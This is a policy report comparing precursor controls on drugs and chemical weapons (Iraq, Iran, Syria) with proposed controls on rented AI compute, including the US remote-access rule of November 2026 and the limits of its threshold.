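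Producers who lose a chemical often look first for a close substitute. Cocaine producers had relied on potassium permanganate, which the 1989 law covered. Sodium permanganate can do the same job, and US production and exports of it surged in the early 2000s. The US government regulated it in December 2006. Over the following years, the price of cocaine doubled, purity fell by 35%, and the number of Americans who reported using cocaine in the past year fell by 32%. The market showed little or no recovery in the five to eight years the studies covered.

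If the regulation caused all this, it is the most successful precursor control on record. But Colombia changed its drug strategy in the same year, shifting its effort from coca fields to laboratories and shipments. Between 2006 and 2009 its cocaine seizures rose by 60%, and it shut down 26% more laboratories. The delay between growing coca and selling cocaine on the street makes the timing hard to interpret here too. Giommoni and colleagues propose a good test, which is to check whether prices also rose in Europe and elsewhere at about the same time. Nearly every country gets its cocaine from South America, so a real shortage of the chemical should have raised prices in those places too. The American figures show that cocaine became scarcer, but the cause remains uncertain until someone runs this test.

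It also isn't certain that sodium permanganate explains producers' recovery after 1989. The cocaine market recovered within two years, about a decade before the surge in the substitute, so producers must have found other sources or methods in the meantime.

Suppliers can also invent a substitute, as they do with designer precursors. In 2014 the UN's drug commission listed one such chemical, which offered a way around controls on a methamphetamine ingredient. It listed more in 2019 and 2020, and the group of 16 in 2024. No study in the Giommoni review measured how any of these listings affected drug supply, but the listings show how quickly a control list can grow when the substances on it are easy to modify.

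Controls can change who makes a drug as well as how they make it. The Czech Republic began to restrict medicines containing pseudoephedrine in 2009, when small "kitchen" laboratories dominated its methamphetamine market. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, examined monthly police and hospital figures from 2004 to 2016, using a method that finds the dates of any changes from the data because the rules had come in gradually. Neither arrests nor hospital treatment for poisoning fell. Producers bought medicines in neighbouring countries instead, and organised groups, some foreign, became more prominent. By about 2014 the country had industrial-style laboratories.

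The evidence that the rules failed to shrink the market is stronger than the evidence that they brought in organised crime. Police figures for 2009, the year the rules changed, were missing, so Petruželka and Barták estimated them. The police also made drug enforcement a priority in 2013, which would by itself have led to more arrests.

Still, it makes sense that a control would favour larger groups, because buying abroad takes money and contacts, and the cost of arranging it matters less to a group that makes a lot of the drug. Researchers offered a similar explanation for Canada, where hospital admissions linked to methamphetamine rose by about 20% after the second and third of three new precursor rules in 2003 and 2004. But Giommoni cites research that found a growing number of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada, which doesn't fit a takeover by a few large groups.

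### Fentanyl moves to Mexico

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, became the deadliest illegal drug in the United States during the 2010s. Much of it came directly from China. On 1 May 2019 China began controlling all fentanyl-related substances as a single chemical family.

Liu (2026), in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that after controls covered the whole fentanyl family, the main risk from China moved from finished fentanyl to precursors, which Mexican groups turned into the drug. American overdose deaths from all drugs kept rising and reached 107,941 in 2022. The controls had dealt with the problem of new fentanyl variants but left most of the ingredients available.

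China has controlled seven more precursors for fentanyl and other drugs since September 2024, and two more since July 2025. Liu warns that a longer list of controlled chemicals does not prove stricter enforcement, and that China has published little about how many licences it has refused or sellers it has prosecuted.

### The supply shock of 2023

American deaths from fentanyl began to fall in mid-2023. Deaths from synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly fentanyl, fell 34%, from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to final figures that Liu cites.

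Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, January 2026) that a major disruption hit the fentanyl trade in the United States and Canada, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". If their explanation is correct, this would be the largest success of precursor control so far. Reuter and Caulkins, who had questioned the earlier findings on methamphetamine, are among the paper's co-authors.

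Drug dealers often respond to a shortage by diluting what they sell instead of raising the price, so a fall in purity can be an early sign of one. The average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in 2023 to about 11% at the end of 2024. The number of fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024 (Petrova, 2026, *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*).

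People who use fentanyl also complained that it was hard to find. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, a conference paper, found the word "drought" in 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.1%) on a Reddit fentanyl forum between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 (3.6%) between July 2023 and October 2024. Reddit users are not typical of people who take fentanyl, and one complaint can prompt others. But the forum's moderators temporarily banned posts about shortages during the later period, which would have lowered its count.

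Canada is a useful comparison because it relies on Chinese precursors, as the United States does, but has a different supply chain. Most American fentanyl arrives from Mexico as a finished drug, while Canadian groups import precursors and make their own. A crackdown at the US border or a war between Mexican cartels should therefore have had little effect in Canada. Yet Canadian opioid deaths also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, along with hospital admissions and ambulance calls for opioid poisoning. Canadian laboratories found more fentanyl analogues in drug samples, as one would expect if dealers could not get enough fentanyl itself.

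The argument is weaker on China's role. Complaints of a drought began in July 2023, and most of China's public measures came too late to have started the decline. The American and Chinese presidents agreed to restore cooperation on drugs in November 2023, China warned its chemical companies that same month, and the new precursor controls took effect in September 2024. These measures could have prolonged a shortage that began for another reason. Chinese firms may have become more cautious earlier, perhaps after US prosecutors charged three of them in June 2023, but that is speculation. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) did report in 2025 that some Chinese suppliers were wary of selling controlled precursors abroad and that Mexican cartels were having trouble getting some key chemicals, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in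 US overdoses*.

### What the critics found

The most detailed challenge is by Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. They reasoned that if purity drives deaths, deaths should also have risen when purity rose. They used the DEA's purity figures to compare two periods across the four main US regions.

| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
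|---|---|---|
| National fentanyl purity | Rose from 12.8% to 25.8% | Fell from 24.7% to 11.2% |
| Monthly death rate, Northeast | Down 20% | Down 49% |
| Monthly death rate, Midwest | Down 45% | Down 48% |
| Monthly death rate, South | Down 15% | Down 47% |
| Monthly death rate, West | Up 9% | Down 44% |

In the first period, purity doubled, but death rates fell in every region except the West. In the second period, purity and deaths fell together everywhere, but so did many other things as the effects of the pandemic faded. Any two series with a similar trend will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. To illustrate this, Dasgupta and colleagues showed that overdose deaths had a correlation of 0.63 with consumer price inflation, higher than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues reported between purity and deaths.

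Some of the apparent rise and fall in purity could reflect a change in which drugs the laboratories tested. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA told its staff to concentrate on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what users buy.

If the purity figures are unreliable, they are poor evidence both for a supply shock and for the claim that deaths did not follow purity in 2022 and 2023. Dasgupta and colleagues also had to compare a single national purity figure with regional deaths, using only 12 to 15 months of data for each period. Their study weakens one of the main pieces of evidence for the shortage but does not show that the shortage did not happen. The Reddit complaints do not depend on the DEA's sampling, and neither does *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, which found falling fentanyl concentrations in the urine of patients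 in Illinois.

Canada's experience also varied more than the national totals suggest. In Toronto, opioid deaths peaked in late 2020 and early 2021, but the average purity of fentanyl stayed high until early 2024. Weaker fentanyl therefore cannot have started the city's decline in deaths, though it may have contributed to the later part.

Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, tried to measure how much of the fall in deaths the drug supply could explain, using fentanyl's share of all illegal drug seizures in each state. That share fell from 28.8% to 23.2% while the monthly rate of opioid deaths halved. They estimate that the drop in fentanyl's share accounts for about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9.2% of the decline.

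The figure probably understates what a shortage could have done. A diluted bag of fentanyl still counts as a fentanyl seizure, so the measure misses dilution, the response to a shortage that Vangelov and colleagues describe. The statistical model also removes any change that affected all states in the same month, as a national drop in potency would. Dahlen and colleagues show that fentanyl's share of drug seizures explains little of the decline, but this finding doesn't cover changes in its potency.

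### Other reasons for the fall in deaths

Several other changes could have reduced deaths even without a precursor shortage. Health services and community groups were handing out more naloxone, a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose, and more people could get treatment. Some users had switched from injecting to smoking or had learned to take smaller amounts. In some areas dealers were mixing fentanyl with sedatives that may have led people to use it less often.

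The number of people at risk may also have fallen. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* (2025) cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. A model published in 2022, before anyone had reported a fentanyl drought, predicted that opioid deaths would peak in 2023 and then decline. Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who study long-term overdose trends, suggest that the pandemic temporarily pushed deaths above their usual path and killed many of the people most at risk. They do not rule out a supply shock as one of the causes, according to a commentary on their argument from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

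These explanations are compatible with a shortage, and the evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. Liu similarly concludes that Chinese controls may have contributed, but that nobody has established that they reduced American deaths. There is fairly good evidence that fentanyl became weaker or harder to find in many places during 2023 and 2024. There is weaker evidence that this saved many lives, and still weaker evidence that precursor controls caused it.

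American overdose deaths from all drugs have continued to fall, from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024 and, provisionally, about 70,000 in 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that deaths in the year to March 2026 were 12% lower than in the year before, although they rose in 430 counties (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*). If a precursor shortage is the main reason, it has already lasted longer than the methamphetamine shortage of 1995, even though fentanyl producers could turn to suppliers in other countries or to different synthetic opioids. A decline this long is easier to explain if fewer people are using opioids.

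## What export controls did to chemical weapons programmes

Governments have used precursor controls against other governments as well as drug producers. Iraq is the best-documented target because UN inspectors spent much of the 1990s examining its contracts, warehouses and bank accounts. Iraq acknowledged that the export controls other countries introduced from 1984 left its chemical weapons programme short of chemicals and equipment. Yet in 1987 and 1988 it filled weapons with about twice as much chemical agent as in all the earlier years combined.

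### How Iraq bought chemicals before 1984

Iraq began making chemical weapons on a large scale in 1981, soon after its war with Iran started. It could not yet make the precursors or production equipment itself. According to *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a study by the UN inspection body UNMOVIC, Iraq imported about 95% of the precursors it used and most of its processing equipment.

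Iraq could easily buy goods for its weapons programmes because no international controls covered this trade. Its agencies opened bank accounts, negotiated directly with suppliers and signed contracts, and the suppliers usually arranged the shipping. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 foreign suppliers provided important goods for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Only some of them knew what the goods were for.

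Iraq needed a cover story, so it ran its chemical programme as the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) explains that the disguise worked because pesticide factories of the time needed similar technology, equipment and raw materials, and Iraq's growing farm sector had a real need for pesticides. Suppliers had little reason to think an order was too large or unusual for its stated purpose.

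By the end of 1984 Iraq had built several production plants, made hundreds of tons of chemical agents and given its forces several thousand filled munitions. New controls could limit its further purchases of chemicals, but it already had the plants.

### The controls and their gaps

In 1984 a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the war between Iraq and Iran. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes the export controls that followed. The United States began to require licences for exports of five chemicals in April 1984 and added three more in September. Other Western countries controlled four chemicals that year. The first rules covered sales to Iraq and Iran, and governments later extended them to other countries. The Australia Group, which first met in 1985, tried to make these national rules consistent.

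By May 1989 the Australia Group had identified 50 chemicals as useful for making weapons, but its members had agreed to control exports of only nine of them to all destinations. For the rest, some governments required licences, while others just gave the list to their chemical companies and urged caution. The members did not agree to control all 50 worldwide until May 1991, after the Gulf War. According to GAO, Germany was the only country that formally licensed exports of chemical manufacturing equipment before 1991.

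### Shortages and record output

Iraq told the inspectors that the controls had significantly affected its weapons programmes in the late 1980s. Its chemical programme ran short of precursors and production equipment. Its biological programme failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated factory, and instead took most of what it needed from civilian facilities. That failed purchase is the clearest effect of the controls, but it also shows how a country with some industry of its own can make up for a refused sale.

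The chemical programme's output is harder to reconcile with a severe shortage. Adding together the amounts that Iraq declared for bombs, artillery and missiles, as reported by the United Nations, gives these totals:

| Year | Chemical agent filled into weapons (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1983 | 230 |
| 1984 | 311 |
| 1985 | 114 |
| 1986 | 324 |
| 1987 | 1,174 |
| 1988 | 917 |
| 1989 | None on a large scale |
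| 1990 | 249 |

The amount of chemical agent Iraq loaded into munitions fell by almost two-thirds in 1985, which could be an early effect of the first controls. But UNMOVIC dates Iraq's supply problems to the late 1980s, and by 1987 Iraq was loading nearly four times as much as in 1984. The controls may have kept Iraq from making even more, but it still made enough for the heaviest use of the war. The pause in 1989 is weak evidence that the controls worked, because the war had ended in August 1988.

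During the war, Iraq could not make agents good enough to store as a reserve, so it depended on continuous production. This should have made the programme unusually sensitive to a break in supply. The programme still grew a great deal, which suggests that no long break occurred.

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 tons of precursors. The shortages could still have been real, since a plant can lack one chemical and have plenty of others. But at least some precursors no longer met the sixth condition for a good control, that existing stocks are small.

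### How Iraq kept buying

Iraq bought supplies for its chemical programme through intermediaries that looked like ordinary buyers. The state oil-refining organisation handled contracts, and chains of brokers abroad placed orders using false end-user certificates that named buyers in other countries. Iraq also moved much of its buying to countries that had no export controls or had not fully applied them. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* adds that Iraq tried to buy whole foreign companies to get technology it could no longer import.

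These networks brought in over 1,000 tons of precursors. In one case, one false certificate was enough to obtain several hundred tons of a key chemical. The longer chains of brokers, banks and shippers made each purchase considerably more expensive, but Iraq had oil revenue to cover the cost.

Iraq also expected the controls to tighten and tried to buy more of some goods than it needed at the time. A government that introduces controls gradually, with public lists and warnings, gives its target time to stockpile.

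After 1988 Iraq started several projects to make critical precursors at home. It had oil, gas and minerals, and it later admitted making 60 tons of crucial precursors for VX, a nerve agent, while acquiring about 650 tons of others. The 1991 war interrupted the projects, so no one can know whether Iraq would have become self-sufficient. UN inspectors took the possibility seriously enough to monitor part of the country's petrochemical and mining industries as well as its chemical imports.

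### An American supplier to both sides

Alcolac International, of Baltimore, made a chemical used in textiles and ink that is also a precursor for mustard gas. American firms had needed a licence to send it to Iran or Iraq since April 1984, but GAO found that six Alcolac shipments, totalling 635 tons, reached the two countries, then at war with each other, through brokers in 1987 and early 1988. About 541 tons went to Iraq and 94 to Iran.

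In April 1988 US customs officers, acting on intelligence, stopped a seventh shipment of 118 tons on its way to Iran. The licensing office had already decided that the shipment needed no licence, because the application used an alternative name for the chemical, and that name was not on the control list. The officers replaced the chemical with water and released the containers, which travelled through Singapore and Pakistan to Iran.

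The authorities stopped about 16% of the 753 tons. If they stop a share *q* of what a buyer orders, the buyer has to order 1/(1 − *q*) times as much to receive the amount it wants, or about 1.19 times as much at 16%. The chemical was cheap. Alcolac invoiced the six successful shipments at about $775,000 in total, although Iran and Iraq presumably paid the brokers more.

Losing the supply route probably mattered more to Iran than losing the chemical, because it would have had to find another supplier. Courts convicted several brokers and Alcolac's export manager, and the company paid a $438,000 fine.

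Iran seems to have turned to another supplier within a year of its American purchases. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* (2019), which draws mainly on government reports, says that an Iranian diplomat had arranged those purchases through a West German company. In March 1989 India's state trading company reportedly sold Iran 60 tons of another precursor. Most of the suppliers the US government identified during the 1990s were in China, India and Russia. One, a branch of a Chinese company, reportedly supplied 500 tons of a nerve-agent precursor in 1998.

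The United States imposed sanctions on many of these suppliers, but the penalties had little effect on firms that did no business there. In 2005 a senior American official complained that China had been unable to stop one trader whom the United States had first sanctioned in 1997. By 2000 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that Iran still relied on foreign suppliers but was "rapidly approaching self-sufficiency".

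Like Iraq, Iran changed suppliers and sought its own production capacity, but the evidence on what it achieved is much weaker. Iran Watch's *Iran Chemical Milestones* (2019) records a CIA estimate of several thousand tons of chemical agents in 1996 and an American judgement ten years later that Iran had a "small, covert" stockpile. Iran says it ended the programme after the war. American intelligence was also badly wrong about Iraq's chemical weapons in 2003.

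### Syria's purchases

Syria's programme also depended largely on imports, according to King's College London's *Syria's chemical weapons*. *Statement on the Historical Role of UK Companies*, which the British foreign secretary, William Hague, made to Parliament in 2014, drew on old government files. It reported that British companies sold Syria several hundred tons of one chemical in 1983 and a similar amount in 1985. In 1986 they sold it several hundred tons of a second chemical and a smaller amount of a third. The government judged it likely that Syria used these chemicals to make nerve agents.

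Britain controlled the first chemical in July 1985 and the other two in June 1986. The first and second can be used to make the same nerve agents, so Syria may have switched chemicals because of the 1985 control, but Hague gives no reason for the switch. Either way, the controls followed the trade, since knowledge of these exports was one reason Britain introduced them.

Later controls still required officials to guess what a buyer would do. In 2003 a British exporter asked about sending ventilation fans to Syria. The fans were not on a control list and officials found insufficient grounds to refuse, but Syria appears to have put them in a chemical weapons facility. In January 2012, according to the UK government's *Statement on exports to Syria*, officials licensed the export of two chemicals to a company that finished aluminium for showers and window frames. They revoked the licences after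 sanctions changed that June. Nothing suggests that this company was a front, but its order shows that a sensitive purchase can look ordinary.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the chemicals it declared, but it kept others. The Wisconsin Project's *A Resilient Threat* describes a network of companies inside and outside Syria that continued to buy for the programme despite sanctions. Syria's forces also repeatedly used chlorine, an industrial chemical with so many lawful uses that no export control could have kept it out of the country.

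The Syrian government fell in December 2024, and its successor has helped inspectors search for what remained of the chemical weapons programme. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, and the inspectors have information about more than 100 others. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) reports that Nidal Sheikhani, director of the Chemical Violations Documentation Center in Syria, told Syrian television that the old government had set up shell companies in various countries to import precursors. The centre wants those behind the chemical attacks brought to justice, so it is not neutral, but his account fits what outside researchers had already described.

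### How governments differ from drug producers

These governments could pay more for a chemical than a small drug laboratory could, and they did not need to profit from the product. They could use a ministry or a national industry as cover. Diplomats could arrange purchases, and Iraqi officials abroad could hand cash to brokers. Governments could also spend years building their own factories.

In other ways a government is an easier target than drug producers. It needs hundreds of tons of chemicals, and few companies can fill such orders. Its plants have fixed locations that inspectors can visit and aircraft can bomb. A control aimed at Iraq also had to work against only one buyer, whereas a drug producer that closes leaves customers for others to serve, which is why Mexican suppliers could replace so many American laboratories.

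That advantage shrinks when governments help one another. US intelligence believes that Iran gave Libya chemical weapons in 1987 in exchange for naval mines. In 2006 American diplomats reportedly said that Iran planned to help Syria build plants to make precursors. A self-sufficient country can therefore supply others outside the control system.

Controls on AI inputs would have to work against governments and large companies, so Iraq's chemical weapons programme is in some ways a better guide than a methamphetamine laboratory. But unlike Iraq, which had to keep buying chemicals, an AI developer can keep using the chips it already owns.

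### How purchase records helped inspectors

A chemical shipment leaves a contract with the supplier, a letter of credit with the bank, a bill of lading with the shipper and a declaration with the customs office. Iraq could hide or burn its own copies of these records, but not those held abroad. UNMOVIC calls studying these records one of its major tools.

Inspectors began with information from the governments of supplier countries, then contacted suppliers directly. In Iraq they searched ministries, examined bank accounts and noted the labels and serial numbers on equipment. They interviewed everyone involved in buying, from senior managers to truck drivers. Iraq knew that the inspectors had information from some suppliers but not exactly what, so it often named suppliers they had never heard of.

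The inspectors could then compare what Iraq had bought with what it could account for, and Iraq had to explain any difference. In 1997 their evidence led them to 275 tons of precursors and 325 additional pieces of production equipment that Iraq had kept from its former programme. Packaging from the biological programme led them to a supplier, whose sales figures helped force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

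But a gap in the accounts does not prove that the missing goods still exist. Before the 2003 invasion, the US government cited Iraq's failure to account for 1.5 tons of VX and 1,000 tons of mustard gas, according to *Iraq Chemical Overview* by NTI, an American security organisation. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. Iraq could not prove this because it had also destroyed many of its records.

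Export controls produced only some of this information. Ordinary trade generates contracts and bank records without any controls, and Britain learned about its 1980s sales to Syria from files on exports that had been legal. Licensing adds an application and a named end user, and prosecutors can bring charges over false statements. But stricter rules also encouraged Iraq to pay cash to avoid leaving a paper trail.

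The records were also far more useful for dismantling Iraq's programme than for stopping it. Inspectors pieced together most of the information after 1991, when a defeated Iraq had to let them in. In Syria, import records helped outsiders understand the programme, but inspectors still could not confirm the government's declaration after 12 years. Real-time information, like the intelligence that led to the 1988 interception, was much rarer.

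### Judging the controls from a few cases

Researchers could compare American states that restricted cold medicines with states that had not yet done so, but they cannot observe how Iraq's programme would have fared in the same war without export controls. Iraq's own account of the shortages is useful evidence because it describes particular purchases that failed. However, its government was under inspection and had an interest in making the programme look limited.

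GAO reported that the number of countries with confirmed chemical warfare programmes rose from about 5 in 1984 to over 20 in 1991, while the lists of controlled chemicals were growing. The number might have risen further without the controls. The war had shown that chemical weapons could be useful, which may have encouraged other governments to seek them. Intelligence agencies may also have become better at finding programmes.

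A government that gave up early because it could not get the chemicals would have left little trace, so a list of known programmes probably makes the controls look less effective than they were. Refusal figures don't show how many buyers the controls deterred either. Between March 1989 and February 1991 the US Commerce Department approved 294 export applications for precursors and refused none. Illicit buyers may not have applied for licences, or officials may have failed to recognise them.

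The cases rule out both the claim that export controls always stop a chemical weapons programme and the claim that they have no effect. Controls that only some suppliers applied did not stop Iraq from arming itself on a large scale, but they delayed its programme, made it more expensive and blocked some purchases.

Iraq did not stop producing chemical weapons permanently until 1991. By then it had lost a war, bombing had damaged its plants, and it faced a near-total trade embargo. Inspectors then destroyed its remaining stocks and monitored its factories. The Iraq Survey Group thought Iraq did not resume production because it wanted the sanctions lifted or feared an attack. All these pressures began within about a year of one another, so it is impossible to tell from Iraq what the embargo would have achieved without the inspectors.

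## Compute hours rented from data centres

Unlike a developer that owns its chips, one that rents them has to keep paying for new hours, and its work stops if the data centre cuts it off. Its position is roughly that of Iraq's chemical weapons programme, which depended on outside suppliers for precursors.

Rented compute hours are the input to frontier AI most like a controlled chemical. The provider bills for them, so it knows who the customer is, how many chips the customer used and for how long. Renters also can't stockpile hours to use after losing a provider, as drug producers can with chemicals.

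Developers can, however, keep the results of hours they have already used. They regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a developer that loses its provider can load the latest copy onto someone else's chips and continue training.

### From parameters to hours

Developers and regulators can estimate the computation for a language model's main training run with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

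The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those are included in the count.

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Training would take

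6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

At about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per compute hour, that is 36 million compute hours, which 20,000 accelerators could supply in 75 days.

Answering users' questions needs only the first two operations per parameter. Serving the model therefore uses as much computation as the main training run once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 45 trillion in this example. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, serving a widely used system can take several orders of magnitude more computation in total than training it.

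### Thresholds in law

Some laws use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

| Measure | Threshold | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | The developer must report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
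| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Exporters need a licence for the weights of closed models | Never enforced, and rescinded in November 2026 |

California also uses the 10<sup>26</sup> figure in a law on frontier AI that it passed in 2025.

These thresholds resemble the declaration thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and none of them limits how much computation a developer may use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using them this way, as a filter for closer examination.

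Most estimates of training computation cover only the main run, but the EU's count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A developer whose main run uses fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations could therefore still exceed that figure under the EU's count.

### Checking the customer

A regulator could ask compute providers to identify large customers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks for advanced AI development, like those banks must run to prevent money laundering. Heim and other researchers later argued that providers could also keep records, verify what customers tell them and enforce the rules, as Ansari (2026) recounts in *Beyond Training*.

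A compute provider would have duties similar to those of a British firm that sells pseudoephedrine. It would also need to find out who ultimately owns the customer, since a new company can rent chips on another's behalf.

The United States already requires such checks for some chip sales. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, began case-by-case reviews of applications to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200 (BIS, 2026). The applicant must describe how the buyer will screen remote users and list any intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that a buyer who rents out the chips may not pass model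 weights trained on them to users not listed on the licence unless BIS agrees.

This leaves much of the checking to the buyer. If a Chinese data centre screens its customers badly, the American exporter may not find out, and BIS has even less contact with them.

### The American rule of November 2026

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could lawfully rent them abroad. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network (Wiley, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to obtain the chips (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*), but a subsidiary in Malaysia could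 still rent them from a data centre that someone else owned.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), narrows this gap. It applies to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled AI chips if it knows they will go to such a data centre. Computing power is significant if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast the chips are, exceeds 12,000,000.

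The licence requirement therefore applies to the chips, although its purpose is to control compute hours. BIS's main leverage over a data centre is its ability to restrict future chip supplies. Centres that were already serving these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

An operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The rule also covers changes of use. Suppose an operator buys chips to serve Brazilian banks and later transfers them to a centre that rents them to a Chinese AI company. The transfer needs a licence if it would take the centre over the threshold, even if whoever now holds the chips had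 no part in the original purchase.

Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the monthly reports are filed.

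The details may still change, because BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. It is unclear whether the threshold applies to a data centre's listed customers combined or to each one separately. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to computing power provided to "companies", and Wiley's to "an entity". If the threshold applied to each customer separately, ten of them could together rent nearly ten times as much from the same centre.

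### How much 12,000,000 TPP allows

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

If these chips ran all month at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform

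760 × (9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 0.4 × (2.63 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds) ≈ 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about ten and a half years. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would take a little over a year.

The 40% figure is generous because it exceeds the range that Denain and Wu expect for the main phase of training. At 30%, the larger run would take 14 years. But an H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, with the same TPP. A developer that managed to do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% could finish in a little over five years.

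Newer chips would not change these times much, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. This makes TPP a better unit for a control than the number of chips. The limit is also low compared with the reporting threshold for data centres in Executive Order 14110, which was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, about 130 times the peak speed of 760 H100s.

One data centre at the limit is therefore far too small to train a frontier model from scratch in a useful time, but it could do many other jobs. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, 760 H100s could process about 8 billion tokens a day with the 400-billion-parameter model.

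### Splitting purchases

The obvious way around the limit is to rent from many unconnected providers. A developer would need about 43 data centres, each just below the threshold, to complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

Pretraining, the main run on a large body of data, is hard to divide in this way because the chips must repeatedly combine their results, and connections between distant data centres are much slower than those inside one. Methods that exchange results less often make a divided run possible, but it is likely to be slower and harder to manage. The 43 sites might also count as linked once the customer connected them, but the licence requirement would apply only if the suppliers knew about the connection.

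A shared register of large customers would help officials detect orders split among providers. Each of the 43 providers would see a moderate order, but an official who could see all the orders would notice that one company was renting more than 30,000 accelerators. The INCB's online system does something similar for chemicals. The register would also need reliable ownership records, because a developer could hide behind intermediaries with no visible connection to it, as Iraq did.

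A register would be most useful for the work that is easiest to divide. Experiments are often separate jobs that can run in different places, and so is much of synthetic data generation. Final training runs take only a small part of research and development compute, so a developer could use its own chips for the one run that needs a large connected cluster and rent small amounts of compute elsewhere for the rest.

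American states that limited sales of cold medicine had a similar problem with buyers who visited several shops. But a frontier developer has to buy on a much larger scale than a small drug laboratory did, and dozens of large contracts are harder to hide than a few packets of tablets.

### Telling training from serving

If a government wanted to restrict training but not ordinary AI services, the provider would have to work out which of the two its customer was running. A large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and in constant communication. Serving a model usually involves smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with the number of users.

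Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from answering users. In this stage of training, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing the attempts is almost the same work as answering users. A customer could also deliberately change the pattern of activity to hide what it is doing.

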